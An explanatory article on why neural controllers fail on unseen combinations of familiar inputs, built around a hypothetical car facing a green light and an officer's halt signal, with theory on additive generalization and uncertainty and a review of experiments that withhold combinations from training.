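# Lack of experience as a cause of confusion in machine learning systems: familiar inputs in unseen combinations

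## What a trained controller has and has not experienced

A neural controller is a neural network that controls a physical or simulated system, such as a car, a drone or a robot arm. It is essentially a very long formula that turns camera images and other sensor readings into steering angles, speeds or joint movements. Nobody writes the rules by hand. Instead, training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the formula, so the controller's behaviour depends heavily on which situations the training contained. Every training set leaves out some situations, including scenes whose parts all appeared many times but never together. The controller can act wrongly in such a scene even if it handles each part well separately.

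Many controllers learn from examples. A person operates the machine while a computer records the sensor readings and the operator's actions, and training adjusts a network until its output resembles what the operator did. The standard version is called behavioural cloning. It requires only pairs of observations and actions, without a reward signal or trial and error, as Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) credits large-scale learning of this kind with the most compelling results in robot manipulation to date, but notes that the resulting controllers remain highly sensitive to lighting, the pose of objects and the phrasing of instructions.

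Other controllers learn from reward. The network acts, usually in a simulator, and a scoring rule grants or deducts points. Training then adjusts the network's numbers to make actions that scored well more likely. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a driving system of this type, in which a reward for obeying traffic lights cut the rate of red-light violations from 3.88% to 2.03%. Such a controller can go beyond the habits of human drivers, but it still depends on experience, meaning the situations used in training, and a simulator presents only the scenes it was built to generate.

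### Familiar parts, missing combinations

A factor is one aspect of an input that can vary by itself, such as the colour of a traffic light or the direction a truck faces. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, give the example of a network trained on yellow apples and green bananas, then tested on a green apple. The green apple is an unseen combination because "apple" and "green" both occurred in training, but never in the same picture. Handling such inputs correctly is called compositional generalization. A blue apple would be harder if training contained nothing blue. In the paper's experiments, no model properly handled values that were absent from training.

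The support of the training data is the set of inputs that had a non-zero probability of appearing in it. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines this set for a robot's instructions as {l : p(l) > 0}, where l is a combination of instruction parts and p(l) is its probability in training. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the process that generated the training data would rarely or never produce.

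Unseen combinations and OOD inputs overlap but are not the same. Suppose a fleet of recording cars films snow only in the mountains and trams only in a city that it never visits in winter. A tram in snow is then outside the support. If the fleet does visit the city in winter but happens not to film a tram in snow, the same scene is inside the support but missing from the data. In both cases the network has no example to learn from. Even one example may not be enough. Agia warns that a controller can be inside the support but in a region where experience is too sparse for reliable behaviour.

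Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, pictures a training set as a region with holes. A collection of cat and dog photographs that lacks certain breeds has holes where those breeds would be. He also separates far out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which look nothing like the training data and are easy to detect, from near ones, which are easily mistaken for normal inputs. Unseen combinations tend to be near OOD, but research long focused on other cases. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work at the time took "out-of-distribution" to mean new classes of object.

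Gaps in the training data are unavoidable because each added factor multiplies the number of possible combinations. If a driving scene has ten factors, such as light, weather and road type, and each has five possible values, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. A data set of one million scenes, no two alike, covers just over a tenth of them. If the values occur equally often and independently, each value still appears in about 200,000 of those scenes, and each pair of values from two factors in about 40,000, so an engineer who checks whether every value is present will find none missing. Even five well-chosen scenes are enough to show every value once.

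Real data sets cover combinations less evenly, because their factors do not vary independently. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the goals people pursue while recording. When a robot's task is to push a block, its arm nearly always moves towards the block from afar, so the recordings rarely show an arm that is far from the block and moving away, though each of these is familiar separately. They use the term "combinatorial gap" for the difference between the combinations the parts would allow and those the data contain. Two networks can agree on all the training data and still disagree inside this gap, since the data give no basis for choosing between them.

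Whether a gap in the training data does harm depends on what is missing. Valdenegro-Toro's claim that "failure is almost guaranteed" outside the training set is too strong for unseen combinations of familiar inputs. In simulation, Wang and colleagues had a robot arm pick up one of four objects, place it in one of four containers and press one of four buttons, which made 64 possible tasks. Training on just 16 of them, chosen so that every pair of values occurred exactly once, gave 78.2% success on the 48 tasks left out. Training on all 64 gave 78.6%. Leaving out 48 three-way combinations hardly mattered because every two-way pairing was in the training set. The choice of factors also matters. In *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (2026), recombination worked for the direction of shadows but failed for the position and direction of a light source.

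### A green light and an officer's halt signal

The example used throughout is a hypothetical driving network trained on two kinds of junction. At the first, the traffic lights work and no officer is present, so the network should go on green and stop on red. At the second, the lights are out and a police officer directs traffic by hand, so it should go when beckoned and stop at the halt signal. The network performs well at both. Then it reaches a junction where the light is green and an officer in the road signals halt.

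The correct action is to stop, because the officer outranks the light. The training data do not show this. The two signals never conflict in any training scene, so "the officer overrides the light" and "the light overrides the officer" fit the data equally well. A green light with a beckoning officer would be just as new to the network but probably harmless, as both signals call for the same action. A green light with an officer signaling halt is a missing pair of the kind that the robot's 16 tasks were chosen to include, and its two signals call for opposite actions.

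This example isn't based on a particular car or accident, but its elements are ordinary. *RSC-GestureNet* (2026), on the recognition of Chinese police gestures, notes that hand signals can override lights and signs, and that missing a stop command can directly affect a vehicle's planning. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reports that autonomous vehicles have failed to obey police gestures, but also cites an independent review reporting that some commercial robotaxis now respond to them.

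### Four forms of confusion

Confusion here means a failure to settle on the right response. The word describes observable behaviour and does not imply any inner experience, such as feeling puzzled. At the junction, confusion could take four forms.

The car may drive past the raised hand at full speed, with the network's output as decisive as it would be on an empty road. Low reported uncertainty does not protect against this kind of confident error. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and then fed it pictures of clothing, and its measured uncertainty was very low for some of the clothes.

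The car may also alternate between braking and accelerating as first one signal and then the other dominates. Agia describes this kind of wavering in robots whose successive action plans conflict, which can cause collisions.

A third possibility is a compromise in which the car enters the junction at half speed, which is wrong under either signal. Datres and colleagues explain that when examples contain several valid actions for the same observation, a network that minimises its average squared error outputs their mean, which is typically not a valid action. For example, a robot arm may be able to reach a point in either of two postures but miss it in the posture halfway between them. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. The researchers found few such situations in the standard simulation benchmarks, where plain averaging networks remained competitive. Their explanation also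 concerns examples that show different actions for the same observation, whereas the conflict at the junction is between lessons about two signals that never appeared together in training.

The last form is a halt. Agia notes that a robot can stall in place when its controller keeps producing the same output. A halt is hard to spot in the constructed example because stopping is the correct response. A bystander can't tell a frozen car from one that is giving the officer priority. The difference shows only in another scene, for instance when the officer beckons under a red light and the frozen car stays where it is.

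### Other causes of the same behaviour

None of these forms is enough to identify its cause. *LightEMMA* (2025) tested vision-language models, networks trained on images and text together, as drivers. In one scene, the light had just turned green while another vehicle stood directly ahead. Some models predicted immediate acceleration and others stayed put. This split over conflicting cues resembles the one at the junction, but a queue at a green light is among the most common sights in traffic, so the split alone is poor evidence of missing experience.

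At least three other causes of confusion need ruling out. The scene may contain a wholly new object, such as a type of signalling device that never appeared in training, so that training lacked the object as well as the combination. The input may be ambiguous, as when fog hides the officer's arm and even an expert couldn't tell a halt signal from a wave. Or someone may have deliberately manipulated the input, for example with a printed pattern designed to make the network misread a sign. Such an adversary has searched for a weakness in the network, and can make it fail even when everything in the scene is familiar.

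Familiar objects can look different side by side, so it can be hard to tell whether a system fails because the combination is new or because it doesn't recognise one of the parts. Nam and colleagues separated these two causes in world models, networks that predict how a scene will change under a given action. They gave some models the true positions of all objects instead of images, so the models had nothing to recognise. In tasks that required contact with objects, prediction errors on new combinations still rose, often by a factor of ten to a thousand. Errors rose far less in tasks with free movement. Poor recognition therefore cannot fully explain the errors, at least where objects interact.

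### Uncertainty that more data can remove

Researchers call the uncertainty in the unseen combination epistemic and the uncertainty at the foggy junction aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing experience, and the right additional data would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with more data. Valdenegro-Toro gives a simple example of each. A classifier trained on a hundred dogs and a single cat does badly on cats, and more cat pictures would fix this. Someone who measures a table with a ruler gets a slightly different figure each time, and further measurements are just as noisy.

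The boundary moves with the means of observation. A coin toss passes for pure chance, yet anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out. A better camera might likewise see through the fog. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and argue that the field uses the pair incoherently, attaching several different quantities to each word. They prefer to ask how far uncertainty would fall with more data. Let H stand for entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is: 1 bit for an even choice between two actions, 0 for certainty. Let pₙ be the prediction after n training examples and p∞ the prediction after unlimited ones. Then

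reducible uncertainty = H(pₙ) − H(p∞),

and H(p∞) is the part that stays.

If the driving network gives "go" and "stop" equal odds at the green light where the officer signals halt, its entropy is 1 bit. The entropy would fall to 0 with unlimited examples of drivers stopping in that scene, so all of this uncertainty is epistemic. When fog hides the officer's arm and the officer means halt half the time, the entropy would stay at 1 bit even with unlimited examples.

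A network that lacks the same examples but outputs 99% "go" has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. Entropy measures the uncertainty in the network's current prediction, so it is close to zero even when the network is confidently wrong.

### A test of cause

Neither the network's outward behaviour nor its own confidence can establish that missing experience caused a failure. Testing that claim requires adding the missing combination to the training data, changing nothing else, and checking whether the failure disappears. For the driving network, that means adding scenes with a green light and an officer signalling stop, each paired with the correct action, and retraining the same network with the same settings. The test must then use new scenes of that combination, because the network could have memorised the ones it was trained on. A second copy of the network should be trained with an equal number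 of extra scenes of the familiar kinds, to show that the content of the new data made the difference, not the amount.

Wang and colleagues came close to this with their robot arm. They first trained it on only four of the 64 tasks, chosen so that every object, container and button occurred once. On the unseen combinations, it succeeded 0.4% of the time. After further training with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, success on those combinations rose to 54.7%. A network trained from scratch on the same total number of demonstrations did much worse, which suggests that the arm already had the skills but could not connect a new instruction to the right ones. But nearly half the attempts still failed, and success on the four original tasks dropped.

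Hansen and Wang (2026) offer less direct support in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. Their world model's errors were concentrated where training data were sparse, and sampling equally from all training tasks reduced those errors without any change to the architecture. This links error to coverage in general, but equal sampling changes the whole data mixture, so the result does not isolate the effect of one missing combination.

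A positive result also holds only for the network tested. Wang and colleagues built a controller that received only the part of the instruction relevant at each moment. It did well on unseen combinations despite sparse training, although the same gap in the training data had severely impaired another design.

That second design had a weakness that more training data could not have fixed. In a further task, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, and the instruction named only the second container. The controller did not receive that name while placing the first object, so it had no information about which container to avoid.

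## What a network computes on a combination it never saw

The training data alone do not determine what a network does on an unseen combination, as the two robot controllers of Wang and colleagues show. Training pushes the output towards the right answer on the training inputs but does not directly constrain it on other inputs, where the output also depends on the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and the training procedure.

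Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, show how large the difference can be. Their networks received the position, shape, size and colour of two simple figures and had to draw the picture. In the training pictures, one figure varied freely while the other kept to one or two fixed configurations, so pairings of two unusual figures were missing. One network had a conventional design, and the other drew each figure separately and then laid one over the other. On pictures like those in training, they scored about equally well, with R² values of 0.948 and 0.957, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always drawing the average picture. Over the full range of pairings, the conventional network scored −0.500 and the other 0.951. The conventional network was large enough for the task, since it scored 0.931 when trained on pictures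 from the full range.

The junction with the officer shows why training data do not determine a network's output on an unseen combination. Take any network that outputs a score for "go", and add the term c × g × h to its score. Here c is an adjustable number, g is 1 if the light is green, and h is 1 if an officer signals halt; otherwise g and h are 0. If no training scene has both, the term is 0 in every training scene, whatever the value of c. Networks that differ only in c therefore give the same scores on all the training data but different scores on the missing scene. More training on the same data does not help, because gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each adjustable number in proportion to its effect on the training error, and c has no effect. So c keeps its starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the procedure penalises large numbers.

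### Two ways to get the officer wrong

Suppose that the driving network converts its score into a probability as follows:

probability of "go" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of +4 then means 98%, a score of 0 means 50% and a score of −4 means 2%. Suppose also that the score is additive, meaning that the network adds one number for the light to another for the officer. Three training scenes then determine the score of a fourth. The table gives two possible training sets, which differ in where the halt signal appears.

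| | Green, no officer | Other light, no officer | Other light, halt signal | Green, halt signal (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: the other light is red | +4 | −4 | −4 | +4 (98% "go") |
| Case B: the other light is dark | +4 | 0 | −4 | 0 (50% "go") |

In Case A's training data, officers signal halt only at red lights, where drivers stop with or without an officer. The halt signal therefore makes no difference to the score (−4 − (−4) = 0). Adding that difference to the score for a green light gives 4 + 0 = +4, so the network confidently and wrongly predicts "go" when an officer signals halt at a green light.

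In Case B, officers signal halt only where the lights are out. Without an officer, the recorded drivers at a dark light went about half the time, so the score there is 0. The halt signal now lowers the score by 4, which cancels the green light's +4 and leaves the output at 50%. A slight movement of the officer's arm or a change in the daylight can then tip the output either way, and the car may alternate between going and stopping. A network that outputs a speed would give an intermediate value. If drivers cross at 50 km/h on green, average 25 km/h at a dark light and stop for the officer, the same addition gives 50 − 25 + 0 = 25 km/h.

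The correct score is −4. If the other scores stay the same, reaching it requires an interaction, an effect that the two signals have only in combination. The term c × g × h is such an interaction, with c = −8 in Case A and c = −4 in Case B. Neither training set contains a scene that would reveal this interaction.

### Why a network might simply add

Real networks can compute far more than sums, so the two cases need some justification. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, supply one for kernel models, a simplified stand-in for neural networks. A kernel model turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation, by a fixed rule. Training only adjusts the weight that each of these numbers has in the output. Very wide networks behave approximately like this, as do networks that start training with large weights. The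 output on an input x is a weighted sum of its similarities K to the training examples x₁ to xₙ:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

The theory assumes a compositionally structured representation, in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many factor values they share. A green light with an officer's halt signal shares one value with a red light and the same signal, and none with a red light and no officer. The assumption is generous because it gives the network cleanly separated factors before it learns the task.

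Under this assumption, Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that the output on an unseen combination is always a sum. It has one term for each factor value and one for each smaller combination of values that occurred in training. They call this property conjunction-wise additivity. With two factors, the output on a training input is

f(x) = f₁(light) + f₂(officer) + f₁₂(light, officer).

The last term lets the model fit any training set, even one that follows no rule. On an unseen pair this term is zero, because no training example shares the whole pair, and only f₁ + f₂ remains. This limit doesn't show up during training, since a model can reproduce every training answer and still only add f₁ and f₂ when given a new pair.

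With three factors, the model can also use what it learned about pairs. If a green light and a halt signal occurred together in sunshine, the model has a term for that pair and can use it in rain. This fits the robot arm's good results after training on the 16 tasks that covered every pair.

Even when the right answer is a sum, the model may get the sum wrong. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, two symbols stand for hidden numbers between −4 and 4, and the model must output their total. It trains only on pairs in which at least one symbol stands for 0. It learns these perfectly but underestimates all the others, giving m(v₁ + v₂) instead of v₁ + v₂, where

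m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

Here p is the number of values that the training set pairs with everything (only one in this case, the 0), and S is the share of the representation that encodes each symbol by itself. If S is 0.4 for each symbol, the remaining 0.2 encodes the specific pair. Then m is 0.67, and the network's answer to 3 + 1 is about 2.7. With p = 3, the answer would be about 3.4.

This error is called a memorization leak. Gradient descent settles on the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, and that solution builds each output from all the available features. Some of those features encode specific pairs of inputs, and they contribute nothing when the pair is new.

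In Case A, the leak would make the driving network less sure of its mistake. Lippl and Stachenfeld analyse a minimal task with the same structure, in which the score on the missing combination is 2S²/(1 − 2S²) times its additive value. With S = 0.4, the score for a green light with a halt signal drops from +4 to about +1.9, and the probability of "go" drops from 98% to 87%. If nearly all the representation encoded specific pairs, the score would approach 0, and the network would be unsure rather than confidently wrong. Very deep random networks tend towards this extreme, where a model is little more than a look-up table of its training data.

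The other failure they identify is shortcut bias. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, like the light in Case A. Their main example is a task in which a context cue determines which of two other features gives the right answer. The hardest version omits from training every input in which the first feature points to category 2 and the second to category 1. The cue alone then predicts the right answer two thirds of the time on the training inputs, but it is always wrong on the omitted ones.

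Success is possible here under conjunction-wise additivity, because training contains the cue together with every value of each feature. Yet each model scored either 100% or 0% on the missing inputs, depending on how its representation divided its weight between single values and pairs. The models that failed relied on the cue and memorised the exceptions. A much wider range of models succeeded when training left out fewer combinations, which made the cue right in only 9 of 16 cases. The junction is similar, because the presence of an officer determines which signal counts.

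### Tests in deep networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained ordinary deep networks, in which every layer could change. Convolutional networks were given groups of handwritten digits, while residual networks and vision transformers, two other standard designs for images, were given groups of small colour photographs. The networks' outputs on unseen combinations closely matched a sum of values for familiar ones. In the addition task, the answers shrank by roughly the same proportion, and they shrank less when the training set covered more values. They also shrank less when the two digits were placed further apart, which weakened the encoding of specific pairs in the convolutional networks. The networks did worse than guessing in the hardest version of the context task and better than guessing in the easier versions.

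The theory and experiments agree only qualitatively. The convolutional networks' representations changed substantially during training, which the theory rules out, and the formula for m did not predict exactly how much the answers shrank. In another set of models, which had learned to separate the factors of simple images only imperfectly, S did not predict the error at all. The experiments also did not include very large models. Addition is best seen as a strong tendency on tasks that a sum can solve, whereas the officer example assumes that the network only adds.

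### What the parts cannot reveal

Some rules cannot be expressed as a sum. One is exclusive-or, the rule followed by a hallway lamp that is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. An additive score for "on" would have to be negative when both switches are down and when both are up, so those two scores would have a negative total. It would have to be positive when one switch is up and the other is down, so the scores for those two cases would have a positive total. But both totals add the same four numbers, one for each position of each switch, so they must be equal, and no choice of numbers can satisfy the rule.

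Suppose a network has seen three of the four positions, with scores of −4 for both down and +4 for each mixed position. Adding the switches' effects gives 4 + 4 − (−4) = +12 for both up, or more than 99.999% "on", but the lamp is off. A better architecture would not solve this, because another lamp, which lights when either switch is up, behaves identically in the three positions seen. A network that correctly predicts "off" for the first lamp has a built-in preference for that lamp's rule, and it would be wrong about the second.

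The junction rule, "Go only if the light permits it and no officer forbids it", does fit an additive score if the halt signal has a large enough weight. If a green light counts +4, a red light −4 and a halt signal −8, every decision is correct, although a red light with a halt signal scores −12 while a red light alone scores −4. In Case A, the training data does not push the halt signal's weight to −8, because a weight of 0 already reproduces every stop.

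Networks can learn exclusive-or when training includes more examples of the same underlying relation. In another of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, six items belong to two hidden groups, and the network must judge whether two items belong together. From "A goes with B" and "B goes with C" it should infer that A goes with C. Kernel models cannot do this, but networks that started with small weights could, because training changed their internal features until interchangeable items activated the same units. A convolutional network partly succeeded with handwritten digits, but only when the digits were not on top of each other. The restriction to sums therefore applies to one kind of learning, and networks that change their features can sometimes overcome it.

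### When the right output is guaranteed

Mathematical guarantees for unseen combinations do exist, but each rests on an assumption about how the parts combine. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove one for models of the form

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …,

where each fᵢ can be any function of its own part of the input. Such models carry over to new combinations if each part is distributed much as before and the parts did not vary too closely together in training. Without further assumptions, they note, even a two-layer network has no guarantee outside the support. And a theorem about sums helps only if the correct answer is a sum. In Case A, the additive calculation extends the training scores exactly as it should, and the car still fails to stop.

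Wiedemer and colleagues go beyond sums. They allow any known rule C for combining the parts, provided that it is sufficiently smooth:

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂), …)

The network must learn the functions φ, which describe the separate parts. Every value of every part has to occur in training, and the data must vary enough to expose each part's full contribution. In the pictures of two figures, every pixel of the rear figure must be visible in at least one training picture. When the researchers narrowed the training data so that the front figure always hid some of the rear one, the R² score over the full range fell to 0.589. When they left out some horizontal positions, the errors rose at exactly those positions. Another network still scored 0.979 although its training data violated the visibility condition, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

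The successful network had the rule for overlaying figures built in. The corresponding rule at the junction is that the officer's signals override the light, and an engineer could build that priority into the controller. The theorem then applies to learning the parts, but it gives no way to discover the priority from data that never show it.

Recognising a new combination is easier than deciding how to act on it. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) study classifiers that must name every factor in a picture. Ordinary training gives zero probability to any combination that never occurred, so a classifier trained this way would mislabel a green light with an officer halting traffic as a familiar scene. Their method learns a separate score for each factor value, adds the scores within each possible combination and corrects for how often that combination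 occurred in training. On a benchmark of water birds and land birds pictured against water or land, with one of the four combinations missing from training, the method raised accuracy on the worst-handled combination from 43.0% to 78.7%.

The proof assumes that the probability of a picture x, given its factor values z₁ to zₘ, has the form

p(x | z) ∝ exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − Eₘ(x, zₘ)),

so that each value makes a given picture more or less likely independently of the others. Mahajan and colleagues then show exactly which new combinations are within reach. They are those that result from adding and subtracting training combinations with weights that sum to 1, a set called the discrete affine hull. A green light with a halt signal is in the hull of Case A:

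(green, halt) = (green, no officer) − (red, no officer) + (red, halt)

Everything on the right cancels except "green" and "halt". Outside the hull, no guarantee of this kind is possible.

The driving network as first described fails this test. Its training scenes showed working lights only without an officer, and officers only under dark lights, so adding and subtracting those scenes can never leave just "green" and "halt". Even if the network's score is additive, any value for the missing scene is consistent with the data. A training procedure biased toward small numbers would happen to give 0. Adding scenes with a dark light and no officer would link the two halves of the training set and determine the value, as in Case B, but that value could still be wrong.

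The hull grows quickly with the number of training combinations. For m factors with d values each, Mahajan and colleagues prove that 2c(md + d log d) randomly chosen combinations are enough for the hull to contain all dᵐ combinations with probability above 1 − 1/c, if d is large. For the earlier driving scenes with ten factors of five values each, and with c = 10, the formula gives about 1,160 of the nearly ten million combinations. Five values may be too few for the theorem to apply, so this figure indicates only the scale. The theorem also covers only recognition. A controller with such a classifier could correctly recognize a green light and an officer signaling it to stop, and still have no rule for which to obey.

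### Confidence far from the training data

One finding about unfamiliar inputs in general is that networks become more confident as the inputs move away from the training data. This seems to contradict another finding, that networks fall back on a cautious average.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves the first for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs 0 for a negative number and leaves a positive one unchanged. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. There, the score of each possible answer changes at a constant rate. Unless two of these rates are identical, the gap between the leading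 answer and the rest grows without limit, and the leading answer's probability approaches 100%. If the driving network's score doubled from 4 to 8, for example, the probability of "go" would rise from 98% to 99.97%. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* adds that ReLU networks become linear quickly in every direction from the origin.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. It is more relevant to raw sensor readings with no upper bound. The result also depends on the architecture. In radial basis function networks, the output depends on the distance to the training examples, and the probabilities become nearly equal far from them.

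Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed the opposite tendency in networks for images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, for instance through rotation, noise or a change from photographs to sketches, the outputs moved towards a constant close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. That guess is the frequency of each answer in the training data for a classifier, and the average answer for a network that minimises squared error. The pattern held across eight data sets and three ways of measuring error.

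Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the size of the signals inside the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds constants called biases. The weights respond mainly to a few directions that matter for the training data, and unfamiliar inputs tend to have only small components in those directions. The signal therefore shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output, and the accumulated biases are close to the constant best guess. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks learn this guess before they make any use of the input, which may help explain why it ends up in the biases.

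The drift has exceptions. Deliberately manipulated digits produced stronger internal signals and moved the output away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces did the same in a network that estimated age. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They do not claim to know in general when the drift will occur.

The constant guess is not always safe either. If drivers go in 70% of the training scenes, the driving network's constant guess is 70% "go". Kang and colleagues show that the training objective affects whether the guess is safe. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action in a ten-way classification task. The reward was +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The network's constant guess is −3.5 for every answer and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often as the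 images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier, trained only to name the right class, almost never abstained.

A green light with a halting officer probably fits neither account. Every sensor reading stays in its normal range, and since the light and the officer's signal are both familiar, there is little reason to expect the network's internal signals to fade. The better guide is then the additive calculation, in which confidence depends on which scenes happened to occur together in training. The same picture therefore gets 98% confidence in Case A and 50% in Case B.

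## Experiments that withhold combinations from training

The junction calculations show what a network could do on an unseen combination. Researchers test what real networks do by removing every example of a chosen combination from a training set, keeping plenty of examples of each part, and training a network on what is left. They compare the network's accuracy on the combinations it has seen and the withheld ones. Since the researchers choose what is missing, they can rule out new objects and unclear pictures as the reason for a drop in accuracy.

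### SCAN, a language of commands

The best-known test of this kind is SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in an artificial language of thirteen words, which Lake and Baroni (2018) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Each command stands for exactly one sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means turn left and then jump. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, at that time the usual design for text, which read a command word by word and then output the actions one at a time.

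The networks' accuracy depended on which commands were withheld from training. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. The networks did much worse when they had to produce longer sequences than any in training. When the training commands required at most 22 actions and the test commands at least 24, the best score was 20.8%. Giving that network the correct number of actions raised its score to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong point was only part of the problem.

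The test most like the junction concerned the word "jump". Training included "jump" by itself and every type of command built from the other verbs, such as "walk twice" or "run opposite left". "Jump" alone made up about a tenth of the training to ensure that the networks learned the word. The networks were then tested on "jump twice" and similar commands, which are trivial for anyone who knows "jump" and "walk twice". Lake and Baroni report that networks "fail spectacularly" at this.

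The networks did far better on the same test when "turn left" replaced "jump", with a best score of 90.3%. This is probably because a left turn is also part of the answer to many other training commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had practised it in varied sequences. The jump action occurred only as the answer to a one-word command. Training presented the two commands equally often, so repetition of a part alone doesn't prepare a network to combine it.

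Lake and Baroni later changed the training instead. They trained a newer type of network on many automatically generated language tasks, and it could then learn new tasks from a few examples supplied with the question. In *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) doubt that this shows a general ability to recombine parts. They think the network had learned the family of tasks that the new ones also came from.

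### Objects, viewpoints and other visual factors

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on images in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. They trained convolutional networks to identify an object's category and the camera's viewpoint, and withheld some pairings of the two. A network might have seen cars and rear views of other objects, but no car from the rear. Accuracy on the withheld pairings rose when training contained more distinct pairings, even with the same number of images. Accuracy on these pairings was also higher when separate networks identified category and viewpoint than when one network did both.

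Camposampiero and colleagues extended this line of work to more than 5,000 trained networks and six image collections. A network had to name every factor in a picture correctly to score a point. The researchers also varied how much a test picture had in common with the closest training picture. If the test picture shows a small blue cube, for example, a small blue ball shares two of its values and a small red ball shares only one. Nearly every network scored perfectly on the combinations it had seen. On two of the collections, most networks also scored about 100% on withheld combinations that shared at least two values with a training picture, but they struggled when the test included pictures that shared only one. The researchers kept the amount and variety of training data the same throughout, so neither can explain the difference.

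The table shows accuracy on withheld combinations for a standard residual network and two modified versions. One version has a separate network for each factor, which makes the model four to seven times as large. The other has a separate first layer for each factor and shares the remaining layers, which increases the number of parameters by 6% to 16%. In this version, an error in naming the shape adjusts the first layer for shape but not the one for colour.

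| Image collection | Standard network | Own first layer for each factor | Own network for each factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN (abstract figures) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| CLEVR (scenes of simple solids) | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| Cars3D (car models) | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |

Separation helps, but even the best version gets between a quarter and a half of the withheld pictures wrong. It also requires someone to list the factors in advance and label them in every training picture. Training for up to 240 times as many steps did not close the gap.

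### An architecture that fits one task

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis found that built-in structure can also be too specific. They used puzzles modelled on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of coloured-grid problems. Each picture contains one object, and an instruction tells the network to move it up or left. Shape, colour and action have two values each, which gives eight combinations. Training included four of them: one starting combination and the three that differ from it in one factor. Three of the four withheld combinations differ from the closest training combination in one factor, and the fourth differs in two. An answer counted only if the whole output picture was correct.

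All four networks did well on combinations from training, although the one designed to detect separate objects reached only 74%. On withheld combinations one factor away, a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, got about 40% right. A convolutional network and a simple fully connected one got at most 10%, and the object-detecting network got 1.3%. None of the four produced a correct picture for the combination two factors away. On combinations one factor away, the convolutional network usually drew the right object but moved it in the direction that object had moved during training, which was now wrong. The driving network in Case A makes a similar mistake when it treats the green light as it always has and ignores the halt signal.

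A network the researchers designed scored 100% on all the withheld combinations. It could only rearrange whole rows and whole columns of pixels, which is what moving an object requires. When the researchers replaced the two movements with rotations by 90 and 180 degrees, the same network solved only some of the combinations one factor away and showed no meaningful success overall. Its perfect score had come from a design that suited movement, and the researchers conclude that good results on withheld combinations do not prove that a network has learned reusable parts.

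### Chains of operations

Other experiments withhold sequences of steps. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply chains of two to six operations to a string of letters. In the simplest version, each operation had its own random table for replacing letters. The researchers withheld a fifth of the possible chains from training. Networks that learned to output only the final string could apply the training chains to new strings, but scored exactly 0% on withheld chains of every length. Networks that also learned to write down the string after each operation were almost perfect on the withheld chains.

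The first type of network did much better with operations such as sorting letters or picking out vowels, sometimes scoring 70% to 100%. Much of that success came from test chains that were equivalent to chains in training. For example, picking out the vowels of a word and then sorting them gives the same result as sorting first and then picking out the vowels, so a network that has learned one chain already has the answers for the other. When Pruthi and colleagues excluded test chains that matched a training chain on even a small share of inputs, accuracy was 4%. When every test chain had an equivalent in training, it was 70%. They argue that a combination should count as unseen only if it produces a result that no training combination produces. By a similar standard, a green light with a beckoning officer is hardly a new case for the driving network.

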